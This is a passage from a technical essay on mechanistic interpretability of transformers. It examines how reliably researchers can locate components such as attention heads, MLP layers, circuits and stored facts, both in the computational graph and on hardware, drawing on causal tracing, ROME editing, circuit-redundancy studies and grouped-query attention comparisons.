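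Designers would also have to choose which of several equivalent graphs to build into a fixed chip. Before production, they could fold the normalisation weights into the next matrix or rotate the residual stream, and the circuits would then hold the rewritten matrices. Dimension 300 would have a permanent address, but the claim that it is unusually large would still depend on which version they chose.

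Even the weights need not all be in the fixed circuits. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the chip supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which fine-tune a model by adding the product of two small matrices to a fixed one. A head with an adapter has some of its weights in permanent circuits and the rest in whatever memory holds the adapter. An adapter could also make the model behave as though a head were gone, while the circuits at the head's address kept working. A head's part of the output matrix has 128 columns, so an adapter of rank 128 could cancel it exactly, if the chip accepts an adapter of that size and precision.

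The numbers in those circuits also differ from Llama's original weights. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's description of its model as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters". The head that Doan and colleagues ablated on a GPU may work differently after such heavy rounding. Repeating the ablation would help a researcher find out, but knowing exactly where the head's weights are on the chip would not.

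## How well components are located in the computational graph itself

A claim about where a component is in the graph can be wrong even if every program that runs the model reproduces the graph exactly. The experimental results may fit several components equally well, or the experiments may measure something other than where the computation happens. A dispute about factual recall shows both problems.

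### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing, their version of activation patching, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that value carries information about the answer.

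Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

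They tested this with an editing method, ROME, which changes a single MLP layer's output matrix $W$. Let $k$ be the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and $v$ an output that would make the model say "Paris". The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where $C$ describes how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. Take two neurons, one output number, $W = (3, 1)$, $k = (1, 2)$ and $C$ equal to the identity matrix. The old output is 5. If we want 10, the formula gives $\hat{W} = (4, 3)$, and 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. Another subject with activations (2, −1) got 5 before the edit and still gets 5. In a test with 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

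In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing predicts where editing works. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact at nine different layers. Many facts appeared to be outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

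ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variance to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the edit had to make the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in tracing itself.

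An edit can change a model's answer even if the edited layer did not store the fact. Suppose layers 4, 5 and 6 each raise the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris" by 2. An edit that makes layer 17 raise "Paris" by 10 changes the answer, although layers 4 to 6 do what they did before. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. They still think that tracing shows where information is during a run, but not where a change to the weights will work best. Their results are compatible with the conjecture that many layers could store a fact, but make a successful edit weaker evidence of where the model had stored the original fact.

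Later work found that the location also depends on the model and the test. Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). Tracing pointed to early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention layers also had large effects. However, holding the most important attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at its noisy value reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. Setting the outputs of five successive layers to zero again suggested that early attention matters in Qwen. Choe and colleagues trust this test most, because information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

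### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can check all the candidate explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* divides an explanation into what the network computes (an algorithm) and where it does so (a set of neurons and connections, with a mapping that gives their values a meaning). Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match it.

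The paper tries both on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. When both inputs are true, the first algorithm's intermediate results are "true" and "false", while the second's are both "false". Both algorithms correctly output "false".

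A single neuron can also have several meanings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true".

| Search | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit | about 536 on average |
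| Circuit interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Some of these differences are probably minor, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. But as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because each task then had fewer spare neurons. Large language models learn many tasks, so the counts from these toy networks may exaggerate the problem for them.

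*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses three responses to finding several explanations that fit the same model. Researchers can accept several explanations if each one lets them predict and control the model well enough for their purpose. They can adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out, as full causal abstraction would. They can also test an explanation against several independent criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

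### Several circuits in one language model

Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, but they can look for a second one that does the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do indirect object identification with all other connections set to zero. In this task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time.

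Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation. Their experiment does not quite show this, because each set of connections ran with the rest of the model switched off, and a circuit that works alone may not be the one the complete model relies on. When they removed only the first set, 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the other connections interfere.

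*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a more encouraging result for a copying task close to induction, in which the model sees A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models, using common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of tokens generally also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could also detect real differences, since it separated two circuits in small transformers that had learned to copy or to answer from memory, depending on a cue.

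The circuits' accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept all the outgoing connections of each selected component, rather than only the selected connections. A test that keeps all of them can support a claim about a set of heads, but not about the connections between them.

The choice of ablation can also mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with their activations on questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing had removed a constant signal the model needed, and there was no sign that the neurons held the name of a particular capital.

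Yavuz then patched groups of 12 neurons in three other models to change their answers to two-step questions, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Patching all 12 neurons was therefore sufficient but not necessary in those cases.

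A circuit found using one task may also matter to many others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) presents ablating selected attention heads as a way to remove a chosen capability. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that in five models, removing the heads and MLP layers in another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing those in its own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied more between sets of examples.

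### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models work in the same way without first explaining either. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. The method makes variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compares internal representations. If two models share an interpretation, each model's representations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model.

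Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If $s$ is the number of times in $n$ rounds that a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With 100 rounds, 100 such results out of 200 give a score of 1, and 200 out of 200 give 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the score on six hand-written algorithms for recognising permutations, with 100 transformers for each. The score was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But making the variants requires knowing which components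 are outside the circuit, so the problem of competing circuits remains.

### Are circuits smaller with grouped-query attention?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of attention affects how concentrated a circuit is. It compares Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share them. The table shows how many ablations it took to cause 80% damage on three tasks.

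| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts are not directly comparable. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head in Qwen disables every query head that shares it. One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore removes six query heads, while two are enough for the same task in Pythia-1.4B. Six ablations could remove up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 for induction in Pythia-1.4B. Only the difference in factual recall is clearly too large for this sharing to explain. Zeroing the output of one query head at a time in both families would give a fairer count without new training.

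Venkatesh's controls rule out some other explanations. Ablating a random head from a middle layer did no damage, and using the same facts for every model in a family controlled for the difficulty of the facts. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts was head 6 of layer 0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top heads for the two tasks shared a key-value head, also in layer 0. These heads may do something that the model needs for almost any text, so a better control would measure how much removing them harms ordinary prediction. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, which needs eight ablations for factual recall according to the text but one according to the table.

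Other results make grouped-query attention a less convincing cause. Llama-3.1-8B also uses it, yet Choe and colleagues found that the model's factual recall depends mainly on early MLP layers, as in GPT models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that in an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only head common to five circuits for indirect objects was in layer 25, not layer 0. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values, preferably several of each kind.

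### Changing the architecture or its execution

Such an experiment would matter because grouped-query attention, which engineers adopted to save memory, limits what the model can learn. They adopted FlashAttention for a similar reason, to reduce memory traffic, but it changes only how the model runs the same trained weights.

Suppose each key were a single number. One head attends most to token A and equally to B and C, while another attends more to B than to C. This is easy if each head has its own keys. If the heads share keys, B and C must have the same key for the first head to attend to them equally, so the second head can't attend more to B than to C. Real keys have many more dimensions, so the limit is less severe, but training still has to find a solution within it.

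Giving each head in a trained Llama model its own copy of the shared keys changes only the execution, because the copies are identical, but training the model with 32 independent sets of keys could produce different heads. DeepSeek's latent attention involves both kinds of change. Compressing keys and values into 512 numbers affects what the model learns, while absorbing the expansion matrices afterwards changes only the execution.

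FlashAttention is algebraically equivalent to ordinary attention, so a researcher can apply an induction-head result from one to the other after checking for rounding differences and bugs. Pythia's heads have no such equivalence to Qwen's, so the researcher has to repeat the experiment to extend a result from Pythia to Qwen.

### Which doubts experiments can reduce

Researchers can rule out some of the explanations that fit one graph by extracting a circuit several times, testing it on new inputs, comparing the effects of zeroing activations and replacing them with other values, and removing competing circuits both separately and together. Some of the remaining explanations may reflect real redundancy. If either of two groups of neurons can produce an answer, more data will not show which one is the true location, and the accurate claim is that either group is enough.

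The same graph can run on hardware in several ways, which creates a separate kind of uncertainty. The program's code and launch settings show which GPU holds a head and whether a kernel stores its attention weights. Further patching experiments on the reference implementation cannot show this, and experiments are needed mainly to find rounding effects and bugs. Running the graph in a different way also doesn't increase the number of circuits that could explain the network's behaviour. The small XOR network would have the same 85 circuits if it were split across several GPUs, because each arrangement would compute the same function of the same weights.
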